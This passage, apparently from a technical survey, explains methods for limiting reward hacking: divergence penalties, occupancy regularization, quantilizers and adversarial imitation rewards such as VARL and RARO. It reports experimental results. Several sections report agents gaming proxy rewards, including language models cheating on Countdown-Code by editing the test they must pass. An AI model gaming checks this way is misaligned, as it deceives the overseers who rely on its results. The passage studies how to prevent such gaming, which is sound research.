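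Suppose the parcel robot's reference policy takes B on 90% of deliveries and the proxy reward depends only on minutes. The best policy under this objective multiplies each reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With β = 1, the robot takes B on 55% of deliveries, whereas without the penalty it would never take B.

The imitation term used earlier for the parcel robot only encouraged it to keep the demonstrated choices likely. A KL penalty is stricter in that it rules out any route the reference policy never takes. If the robot ever takes such a route, the divergence is infinite, and no finite reward can make up for it.

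The KL penalty is much weaker against behaviour that is rare but possible under the reference policy. Suppose the proxy wrongly gives some answers very large rewards, and the reference policy produces an answer with a reward of about *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A model that produces such an answer with probability 10/*t* raises its average proxy reward by about 10. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.15 if *t* is 1,000 and about 0.0003 if *t* is a million, although the gain in reward is the same.

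Kwa and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high proxy return with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy. If the extreme rewards are errors, these policies may be no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the KL penalty can work well if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, though they doubt that errors are independent in practice.

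They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. For one of them, they also searched for text with the highest possible reward. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have raised average reward by less than 0.03 but produced a divergence of about 13, because the text was so improbable. A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for passing a test, rules out this type of failure. But agents can still hack such a reward, and a KL penalty did not stop models from cheating on the Countdown-Code puzzles.

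Other measures of distance penalise extreme departures more heavily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on the Rényi divergence stops the proxy reward from growing without limit for a broad class of reward distributions. A more general guarantee is based on the closely related chi-squared divergence.

### A guarantee for correlated proxies

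Laidlaw and colleagues start from the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, measured only on the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

r = expected value over μ_ref of [ (R̃ − J̃_ref)/σ̃ × (R − J_ref)/σ ]

In this formula, *R̃* is the proxy reward, *J̃*_ref is its average under the reference policy and σ̃ is its standard deviation. *R*, *J*_ref and σ are the same quantities for the true reward. A proxy with a positive *r* is an *r*-correlated proxy. It may be wrong by any amount in places the reference policy never reaches. An agent has hacked the proxy if the agent's true return falls below the reference policy's.

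Let *g* be the increase in proxy return over the reference policy, in units of σ̃. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(J(π, R) − J_ref) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [ g − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ]

The left side is the true improvement, in units of σ. On the right, √(1 − *r*²) measures how unreliable the proxy is. It is 0 for a perfect proxy and close to 1 for a poor one. The last factor contains the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

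χ² = sum over s and a of (μ_π(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a))² / μ_ref(s, a)

Dividing by μ_ref makes χ² large when the agent often does what the reference policy rarely does. If the agent confines itself to a fifth of the reference policy's behaviour, in the same proportions, χ² is 4, and if it confines itself to a tenth, χ² is 9.

If a proxy has *r* = 0.8, then √(1 − *r*²) is 0.6. A proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations at a divergence of 4 guarantees a true improvement of at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. For a gain of 1.6 at a divergence of 9, the lower bound is (1.6 − 0.6 × 3)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true return may have risen or fallen.

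The proof splits the standardised proxy reward into *r* times the standardised true reward and a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of behaviour can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √(1 − *r*²) × √χ² of the proxy gain, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

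A worse proxy (lower *r*) reduces the largest improvement the formula can guarantee, even though the formula divides by *r*, because the same inequality limits *g* to √χ². The guaranteed improvement is at most half of √χ² when *r* = 0.8 and about 15% of √χ² when *r* = 0.3.

The bound leads directly to a training objective, in which the agent maximises

J(π, R̃) − λ √χ², with λ = σ̃ √(1 − r²)

A more reliable proxy needs a weaker penalty. In the later hall, for example, suppose the reference policy takes D on 90% of deliveries and E on the rest. The proxy −(minutes) − 5 × (people) omits glass but gives the correct returns for D and E, so its correlation with the true reward is 1. The robot can then maximise the proxy without a penalty and will correctly choose D, as long as it considers only D and E. The bound does not apply to C, which the reference policy never takes.

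### Why similar actions are not enough

The KL penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions. In longer tasks, two policies can choose nearly the same actions and still end up in very different states. Suppose a robot can leave a safe area through a door that locks behind it. The reference policy goes through the door on 0.1% of steps, and a new policy does so on 1%. The KL divergence between them at each step is only about 0.014, but after 100 steps the reference policy has left the safe area in about 10% of runs and the new policy in about 63%.

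Laidlaw and colleagues observed this in a simulator where an agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts most weight on the cost of the insulin. A policy that was slightly more likely than the reference policy to give a little less insulin acted almost identically, but the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. They also prove that for almost any penalty on differences between action probabilities, there are tasks in which an agent can improve its penalised score while its true return falls below the reference policy's.

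For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent because one choice determines the outcome. The KL versions are also equivalent if each word counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of words leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, where other people and programs affect what happens next.

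The type of divergence also matters. If a behaviour is 1,000 times as common under the new policy as under the reference policy, the KL formula uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 6.9, while the chi-squared formula uses the ratio minus one, 999. In the earlier example with enormous rewards, the KL divergence shrank towards zero as *t* grew from 1,000 to a million, but the chi-squared divergence would grow from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

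Occupancy measures are harder to compare than action probabilities because nobody can compute them exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the difference by training a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the agent's steps from an equal number of the reference policy's steps. Suppose 30% of the agent's steps and 10% of the reference policy's steps are in a corridor. The correct odds that a step in the corridor came from the agent are then 3 to 1. These odds are the ratio μ_π/μ_ref, and averaging the ratio minus 1 over the agent's steps gives an estimate of χ².

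Their algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), alternates between training the discriminator and training the agent. At each step, the agent receives

R̃(s, a) − (λ/√χ²) × μ_π(s, a)/μ_ref(s, a)

so the proxy reward counts for less wherever the agent goes more often than the reference policy.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators, on a chatbot, and in the gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. They cloned the simulators' reference policies from a standard model of human driving, from real and hand-written lockdown strategies, and from an insulin controller tuned by the simulator's designers. The chatbot's reference policy was a small language model after supervised fine-tuning. Its proxy reward was a learned reward function with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion parameters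 stood in for the true reward. They made the gridworld's reference policy by training a policy on the true reward and adding some random actions.

The table gives the median true return over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
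|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked the proxy in every environment. In the insulin simulator, the KL penalty on actions prevented most of the damage but left the patient slightly worse off than under the reference policy. The occupancy penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, it achieved only about 11% of the possible improvement, and the best of the six penalties there, a KL penalty on the states visited, achieved about 21%.

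For the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty's main advantage was that results varied less between training runs. Laidlaw and colleagues had another language model compare the chatbot's answers with the reference policy's. With the chi-squared penalty, the chatbot won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in all five runs. With the KL penalty, it won only 12% in one run.

The results depend heavily on the penalty's weight. In the traffic simulator, an occupancy penalty with a quarter of the best weight left the true return at −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. In the insulin simulator, five times the best weight gave a true return of −113.3, well below the reference policy's. The theory doesn't predict the insulin result, so the approximations in training are probably responsible. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weights using the true return, which a designer would not normally know.

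### Preparing for the worst reward function

Many different true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With the true reward scaled as before, they find that the worst-case improvement over the reference policy is

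r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Unlike the earlier bound, which divides everything by *r*, this formula multiplies *g* by *r* and subtracts *g*² from χ² under the square root. Part of the agent's departure from the reference policy raises the proxy reward, and because the correlation is *r*, that part adds *r* units of true reward for each unit of proxy reward. Only the rest of the departure can lower the true reward. Because the formula gives the exact worst case, the earlier bound can never guarantee more.

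| Correlation *r* | Proxy gain *g* | Divergence χ² | Bound by Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case found by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.375 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 9 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.875 | 1.15 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 4 | −1.36 | −0.81 |

The two differ little in the cases worked out above, but they differ more when the proxy reward is poor or when almost all of the agent's departure from demonstrated behaviour serves to raise it.

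Liu and colleagues also offer a version for designers who know which features matter but not their weights. The agent considers only weighted sums of those features as possible true rewards, which rules out many implausible rewards and makes the agent less cautious. The designer can also see from the worst-case weights which features the agent's policy neglects. However, this version lost much of its advantage in tests where the true reward contained a feature missing from the list, so it would not protect the parcel robot if the designer had forgotten to list glass.

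In Liu and colleagues' experiments, their agents had higher worst-case returns than ORPO's and competitive true returns. Part of ORPO's weakness came from updating its discriminator only a few times in each round, which made its estimates poor, so the agent still went to places that the reference policy never visited. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits. Accurate estimates need a lot of data, though. Liu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes about sixteen times as many samples.

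### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed another way of limiting optimisation, called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions the reference policy might take by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability under the reference policy. When *q* is 1, the quantilizer copies the reference policy, and as *q* approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary maximiser restricted to actions the reference policy might take.

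A quantilizer can make no behaviour more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If the reference policy causes an accident in 0.1% of runs and *q* is 5%, the quantilizer causes an accident in at most 2% of runs. This limit holds whatever the proxy's errors are, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how the proxy correlates with the true reward. However, the quantilizer must choose among whole runs. If it chose each action separately, the likelihood of a behaviour could be multiplied by up to 1/*q* at every step.

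The limit still allows harm, because the quantilizer can make a rare disaster more frequent if its proxy reward is high. Suppose the reference policy in the later hall takes D on 90% of deliveries, E on 9% and C, the route across the glass, on 1%. The proxy again omits glass, so it ranks C first. With *q* = 10%, the quantilizer takes C on 10% of deliveries and D on the rest, for an average true return of −7.7. This is far better than the −23 of a robot that always takes C, but worse than the reference policy's −6.26.

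### What the guarantee requires

The bound by Laidlaw and colleagues applies only to behaviour that the reference policy shows at least occasionally in the environment where the agent will work. Demonstrations from the training hall therefore provide no guarantee in the later hall. The designer would need demonstrations from the later hall, or a demonstrator whose habits are known to carry over to it.

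The designer must also know the correlation *r*, which depends on the unknown true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues derive *r* for a reward function learned from data from the function's accuracy. If the function's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, *r* is at least 0.8. For a hand-written proxy, people could score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and compare their scores with the proxy's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge having no principled way to choose *r* in practice. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

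Rare disasters make *r* particularly hard to estimate. For the reference policy that crosses the glass on 1% of deliveries, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is about −0.61, because crossings do so much harm and the proxy reward for them is so wrong. But about 60% of samples of 50 deliveries would contain no crossing, and the correlation would look perfect in a sample with only D and E. Even a designer who cautiously assumed that *r* was 0.9 would get a dangerous result. For a robot that always takes C, the proxy gain is 7.3 standard deviations and χ² is 99, so the formula appears to guarantee that the true reward rises by 3.3 standard deviations, when it actually falls by 9.8.

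Finally, the reference policy must be good enough to be worth staying near. The guarantee is only relative to that policy, so an agent can satisfy it and still perform badly. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested penalties in the same environments except the chatbot. Their reference policies were traffic and insulin policies cloned from only a few demonstrations, and a tomato robot that had learned to water only some of the plants. These policies were too poor for any of the penalties to succeed, even though they chose the divergence and weight using the true return.

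Their own method uses the reference policy for comparison instead. It trains an agent on the proxy, collects judgements of whether a run by the agent or one by the reference policy is better, and uses them to learn a correction to the proxy. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that lost the comparison. After several rounds, the agents outperformed the reference policy in all four environments. The method still matched or outperformed the alternatives when the reference policy was random, because comparison with even poor behaviour can reveal that an agent is doing something worse. It needs many comparisons, 361 per round for traffic and 6,241 for the pandemic. The experiments generated these judgements from the true reward, and people would be slower and less consistent.

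### The cost of staying close

A penalty for unusual behaviour also discourages good unusual behaviour. It would have counted against AlphaGo's move 37, which went against what Go players learn. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation below 1 between the proxy and true rewards, there are tasks where some policy raises both rewards using only familiar behaviour, yet the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement for any policy. In such a task, an agent that maximised the bound would have no reason to leave the reference policy.

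*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) examined how often a penalty for distance from a safe reference policy can separate good departures from bad ones. It compared the reference policy with a good policy, trained on the true reward, and a policy that hacked the proxy. A useful penalty weight λ must give the good policy the highest score. Suppose the good policy gains 2 points of proxy reward at a distance of 4 from the reference policy. It outscores the reference policy only if λ is below 0.5. If the hacking policy gains 10 points at a distance of 5, the good policy outscores it only if λ is above 8, so no weight satisfies both conditions.

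They made this comparison in four gridworlds, with ten training runs in each. The table gives the share of runs in which a suitable weight existed. The ranges cover two types of divergence and two ways of making the trained agents' policies partly random.

| Environment | Runs with a suitable weight |
|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 40–100% |
| Box Moving | 0–60% |
| Tomato Watering | 0–30% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% |

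In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent can flip a switch that makes worthless rocks appear to be worth ten times as much as diamonds. A penalty for departing from demonstrated behaviour that is strong enough to make this unattractive also keeps the agent from collecting diamonds more efficiently. The test ranks only three policies in each run, so it might leave out another policy that does reasonably well under a penalty even when the best one loses.

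Opryshko and colleagues use trusted behaviour to learn what is valuable, without requiring the agent to stay near it. Their agent first learns to predict rewards and returns from experience that contains no hacking. Later, when it receives a reward it did not predict, it simulates training with and without the experience that produced it, and evaluates both policies using its current predictions. It discards the experience if the policy trained on it scores worse. In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward, but it made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower in the robot tasks.

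The early experience must be free of hacking, and the predictions learned from it must already rank hacking below honest behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues describe a boat-racing game where the agent earns points for collecting boosts along the course. An agent that learned from ordinary races that boosts are valuable would not rank circling forever to collect them below racing honestly.

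## Rewarding success and resemblance together

A designer can reward the agent both for succeeding at the task and for resembling the demonstrations in chosen respects, instead of penalising every departure from a reference policy. The demonstrations then show how to reach the goal that the success reward sets.

How an agent completes a task can matter a good deal. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward functions, on a simulated humanoid that had to push a package to a target. The humanoid threw the package to the target instead. A throw and a gentle push can earn the same reward for delivery, and the difference between them is easier to demonstrate than to write into a reward function.

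### Generative adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon devised a way to turn resemblance into a reward. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning, has no task reward and repeats three steps:

1. The agent performs the task with its current policy.
2. The algorithm trains a discriminator to tell the agent's steps from the demonstrator's.
3. The algorithm adjusts the policy by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for steps that look more like the demonstrator's to the discriminator.

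Let *D*(*s*, *a*) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrations, when it sees equal numbers of steps from both sources. With unlimited data, the best estimate is

D(s, a) = μ_demo(s, a) / [ μ_demo(s, a) + μ_π(s, a) ]

The parcel robot's demonstrator took route B on 90% of deliveries and route A on 10%. The best discriminator's scores depend on how often the robot takes each route.

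| Robot's share of B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.48 |

A robot that takes both routes equally often gets more reward from B, so it starts taking B more often. If it takes B more than 90% of the time, A gives more reward. The robot therefore settles at the demonstrator's proportions, including the occasional lapse. With an ordinary reward function, the reward for a route would not depend on how often the robot took it.

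Ho and Ermon prove that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to bringing the agent's occupancy measure close to the demonstrator's. With their discriminator, the measure of closeness is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(μ_π, μ_demo) = KL(μ_π, m) + KL(μ_demo, m), where m = (μ_π + μ_demo)/2

This divergence between the two occupancy measures is zero only when they are identical. Unlike the KL divergence from a reference policy, it never exceeds 2 log 2 (about 1.39), even if the agent does something the demonstrator never did. A large enough task reward can therefore outweigh it.

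Unlike behaviour cloning, this method also covers situations the agent reaches by mistake, because the agent loses reward for going there. This helped in Ho and Ermon's tests on nine simulated control tasks, where the demonstrators were policies trained on the true reward and each demonstration had about 50 steps. On a simulated humanoid, their method matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on Reacher, a simpler task.

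The method requires fewer demonstrations, but its agents needed about as much experience as it took to train the demonstrators from the true reward.

### A reward for the goal and a reward for style

In 2018, Kang, Jie and Feng added a task reward to adversarial imitation. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) describes their method as matching occupancy measures while the agent learns from reward. In the notation used here, the agent maximises

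J(π, R) − λ × JS(μ_π, μ_demo)

This resembles the penalised objectives that protect against a faulty proxy, but Kang and colleagues meant it to guide exploration. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (2019) explains that places the expert often visits may offer higher and more frequent rewards, so they are worth exploring. If the task reward arrives only at the end, the discriminator's score gives the agent something to learn from before its first success.

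Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, used the same combination to control how simulated characters move. AMP stands for adversarial motion priors. At each step, the character earns

0.5 × (task reward) + 0.5 × (style reward)

The task reward might measure how closely the character keeps to a target speed. The style reward comes from a discriminator trained on recordings of human movement. Such recordings show a person's poses but not the forces behind them, so the discriminator compares pairs of consecutive poses instead of states and actions. It learns to give 1 to recorded pairs and −1 to the character's, and the style reward is

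max[ 0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)² ]

This is 1 for a score of 1, 0.75 for a score of 0, and 0 for a score of −1.

The discriminator receives the speed and rotation of the pelvis, the angles and velocities of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet. It receives no information about the task, so designers can use the same recordings for several tasks. In one test, the recordings showed people walking, jogging and running. The character walked when the target speed was about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5, although nobody had specified which recording to use at which speed.

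The character could also combine movements in ways the recordings did not show. Peng and colleagues supplied separate clips of people walking and people punching, but none of a person doing one after the other. The character still learned to walk up to a target and punch it. The discriminator compares only one step at a time, each lasting a thirtieth of a second, so the task reward determines the order of longer movements.

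### Multiplying correctness by resemblance

Damani and colleagues adapted this approach to language models with verifiable rewards. Their method is called verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning, or VARL. For an answer *y*, the reward is

reward = C(y) × D(φ(y))

Here *C*(*y*) is 1 if the answer passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. *D* is the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. The feature map φ selects or summarises the parts of the answer that the discriminator compares. In bug fixing, for example, φ removes the model's reasoning and keeps only the repaired program.

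The generator, which writes the answers, and the discriminator start as copies of the same language model, but the discriminator has an extra part that outputs a probability. The discriminator trains only on answers that pass the check, because its score for a failed answer has no effect on the reward. It therefore learns how the generator's passing answers differ from the demonstrations, rather than how to spot obvious failures.

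The average reward is the share of answers that pass, multiplied by the average score of those that do. For the best possible discriminator, Damani and colleagues show that the average score is

1/2 − (1/4) × sum over z of [ρ(z) − π(z)]² / [ρ(z) + π(z)]

where ρ(*z*) and π(*z*) are the shares of demonstrations and of the model's answers that have features *z*. The maximum is 1/2, which the model reaches when its answers have the same mix of features as the demonstrations.

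Using the probability *D* itself as the score also ensures that a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one, which earns 0. Some imitation methods instead use the logarithm of the odds, log[*D*/(1 − *D*)], which is about −1.4 when *D* is 0.2. Multiplied by *C*, this would give a correct answer in an unusual style a negative reward.

### Bugs, stories and puzzles

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks.

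| | Bug fixing | Stories | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| Training examples | 22,000 human repairs | 25,000 human stories from Reddit | 15,000 answers by o4-mini, 10% of them cheating |
| Check used in training | Program passes its tests | AI judge prefers the story to a human one | Submitted solution passes the submitted test |
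| What the discriminator compares | Repaired programs | Short descriptions of the stories | Solution and test files |
| Measure of success | Repairs that pass | Wins against human stories | Puzzles actually solved |
| Before VARL | 50% | 2% | 20% |
| After VARL | 65% | 22% | 60% |

In bug fixing, VARL was about as accurate as training on the tests alone, but its edits closely matched human repairs in size. When Damani and colleagues used the discriminator's score without the tests, the edits stayed small but accuracy did not improve, much like the results of supervised fine-tuning.

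The stories had no objective check, so a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, judged them against human stories during training, and a stronger model, GPT-5.5, did the final evaluation with different instructions. Training on the judge's preference alone led to a slightly higher win rate than VARL, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, which hardly ever happened with the other methods.

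The formula for the discriminator shows how VARL counteracts such habits. Suppose that tone were the only feature and that half of the model's winning stories were ominous. An ominous story would score 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. The reward for a winning story would therefore be roughly four times as high if its tone were different. A judge who reads one story at a time could not discourage the habit in this way, because a single ominous story has nothing wrong with it. VARL's 22% is still well below the 50% that would put its stories level with human ones.

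On Countdown-Code, where a model can cheat by editing the test, a model trained with VARL solved almost as many puzzles as one trained on the true reward. Cheating rose briefly after about 30 training steps and then fell, ending at about 1%. Damani and colleagues compared VARL with fine-tuning on the demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The cheating rate for that method was above 96% whether they set the penalty's weight β to 0, 0.001 or 0.01.

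They attribute the failure to the KL penalty comparing text token by token (a token is a word or part of one), because a cheating answer can reuse most of the wording of an honest one. But the penalty's weights (β) may have been too small. Suppose the fine-tuned model cheated once in 1,000 answers. If its cheating answers kept their usual form, cheating every time would mean a KL divergence of about log 1,000, or 6.9. At a β of 0.01, the penalty would be only 0.07 points of reward, while a model that honestly solves 20% of the puzzles gains 0.8 points by always cheating. A much larger β, which the experiment did not include, might have prevented the cheating. On stories, however, raising β already limited the gain in win rate, and even with the largest value, the stories were less like human ones than VARL's.

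### Adding or multiplying the two scores

Peng and colleagues add the two rewards, and Damani and colleagues multiply them. The difference matters most when an agent can pass the check by cheating. Three possible answers to a Countdown-Code puzzle, with invented resemblance scores, can illustrate this.

| Answer | Check | Resemblance | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
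| Hacked success | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Well-styled failure | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Addition and multiplication rank the answers in the same order, with honest success first. But an honest attempt can fail. If a model solves 20% of the puzzles it attempts, an honest attempt earns on average 0.2 × 1.60 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.80 under addition. Cheating always passes and earns 1.05, so the model learns to cheat. Under multiplication, an honest attempt earns on average 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12, and cheating earns 0.05.

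With these scores, an honest attempt scores higher than cheating under addition only if the model can solve more than 45% of the puzzles, while under multiplication the threshold is about 8% (0.05/0.60). A designer who adds the scores could also favor honesty by giving resemblance a weight of 1.5, so that an honest attempt would score 1.10 and cheating 1.075. But the right weight depends on how often the model succeeds, which changes during training, whereas multiplication doesn't require choosing a weight.

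Damani and colleagues found that how the two rewards were combined made little difference to bug fixing, but that adding them did much worse on Countdown-Code. The two rewards rarely conflict in bug fixing, because resemblance improves gradually as the edits get smaller, and a small edit does not stop a repair from passing its tests.

Multiplication works poorly when success is rare, because if every attempt fails, every product is 0 and the agent learns nothing from how closely its attempts resemble the demonstrations. The sum would still guide it towards places the demonstrator visited, which was the reason for Kang and colleagues' method. Addition therefore suits an agent that needs help finding its first success, while multiplication suits one that already succeeds sometimes but can easily cheat.

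### Imitation without a check

Many tasks have good examples but no automatic way to check answers. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained language models to reason on such tasks using relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization (RARO). Expert answers often omit the reasoning behind them, so supervised fine-tuning has no reasoning to copy. In RARO, the model writes its own reasoning before each answer, and its reward depends on how the answer compares with the expert's.

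One language model serves as both policy and critic. As the critic, it is given an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. On mathematics, the critic receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. The critic therefore has a higher expected reward from declaring a tie than from guessing when its chance of being right is below 55%. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess at random once the policy's answers were as good as the expert's, and the rewards would be mostly noise.

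Cai and colleagues tested RARO on arithmetic puzzles, general mathematics and poetry. In the puzzles, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and it has no test file to edit. They used GPT-5 to judge the poems against human ones.

| Task and model size | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
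| Mathematics problems solved, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to human ones, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

These gains contrast with VARL's experiments, in which the discriminator alone did not make models much more accurate. RARO's critic reasons before it judges and compares answers side by side, which probably explains part of the difference. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO's accuracy on mathematics was 41.3%. It fell to 35.9% when the critic could not reason first, and to 36.9% when the critic was given one answer at a time. Supervised fine-tuning reached 35.7%.

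The demonstrations were also unusually informative. Cai and colleagues discarded puzzles that GPT-5 could not solve, and the mathematics demonstrations were the correct final answers. During training, the critic could therefore always compare the policy's answer with a correct one. RARO removes the need for a program that checks answers, but the puzzle and mathematics experiments still relied on correct answers. The poems are better evidence for tasks without such a program, although they depend on one language model's preferences.

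The critic remains useful after training. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from about 58% to 68%. But RARO needs more training steps than learning from a check does, and each step took 15% to 32% longer, so there is little reason to give up a reliable check where one exists.

### Choosing what to compare

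A discriminator uses whatever difference best separates the two sources, whether or not the designer cares about it. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator the full text of each story, it relied heavily on length, so the model's stories grew and shrank during training and won less often. In the main experiment, a language model first reduced each story to a few sentences on plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, which made length much harder for the discriminator to use.

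Leaving out too much can hide differences between the learned behavior and the demonstrations. When Peng and colleagues removed velocities from their discriminator's inputs, a character that was supposed to learn to roll lay on the ground in a fixed pose. If the parcel robot's discriminator compared only minutes, a four-minute route past people would look the same as B. In Countdown-Code, a feature map that dropped the test file would have hidden the edits that reveal cheating.

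The designer therefore has to know which features matter, much as when writing a reward function. This is easier in one respect, because the designer only has to name the features and the demonstrations supply the right values. For stories, Damani and colleagues could name the features with a written prompt.

### Unstable training

The agent and the discriminator each change what the other learns from. For example, if the agent cheats, the discriminator learns to give cheating a low score, and the agent stops. If the discriminator trains only on recent answers, its training data then no longer includes cheating. The discriminator may lose the ability to detect cheating, which would then raise the agent's reward again.

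Cai and colleagues observed this kind of cycle. Normally, half of the critic's examples came from a store of all past answers. When they removed the store, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually output a tie every time. Accuracy on mathematics was 35.4%, no better than with supervised fine-tuning. Even with the store, the rewards for poetry oscillated.

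VARL uses a similar store, drawing half of the discriminator's examples from recent answers and half from all of training. Damani and colleagues also trained the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps. Later, they paused its training whenever it classified at least 80% of the latest answers correctly, so that it would not get too far ahead of the model. They say these measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. For Peng and colleagues, the most important measure was penalizing the discriminator when its scores changed sharply near the recorded movements. Without this penalty, performance fluctuated widely during training.

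### Flawed demonstrations and new solutions

VARL worked despite cheating in 10% of its demonstrations because, when cheating began to spread, it was much more common in the model's own answers than in the demonstrations. If 96% of the model's passing answers were cheats, the best discriminator would score a cheat at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.96), or 0.09, and an honest solution at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.04), or 0.96.

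The same formula predicts that about one in ten passing answers should still be a cheat, because cheats would score higher than honest solutions if the model cheated less often than the demonstrator. Route A likewise scored higher when the parcel robot took it too rarely. The measured rate of cheating was much lower than predicted, possibly because the store of past answers kept examples from the early burst of cheating, which made cheats look typical of the model. This result may not carry over to other settings, and the discriminator would reward cheating if most demonstrations were dishonest.

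Good behaviour that is missing from the demonstrations also loses reward. Peng and colleagues measured this by training characters to move at target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. With recordings of walking, jogging and running, the average task return was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. With running alone it was 0.63, and with walking alone 0.46. The characters trained only on walking never ran, even when the target speed required it. Varied recordings do not fully solve this, because the policy tends to copy a few of them and may leave out others that would suit the task better.

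Multiplying the two rewards can make this worse. The best possible discriminator gives a score of 0 to any feature that never appears in the demonstrations, so a correct solution with such a feature would receive no more reward than a failure. If the rewards were added, it would still receive the full task reward. Real discriminators are less exact, and the feature map can leave out aspects of a solution that are allowed to differ from the demonstrations. For example, VARL's discriminator is not given the model's reasoning about a bug, so the model can arrive at a repair in a way no programmer would, as long as the finished program looks like a programmer's work.

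## Inferring one objective from both sources

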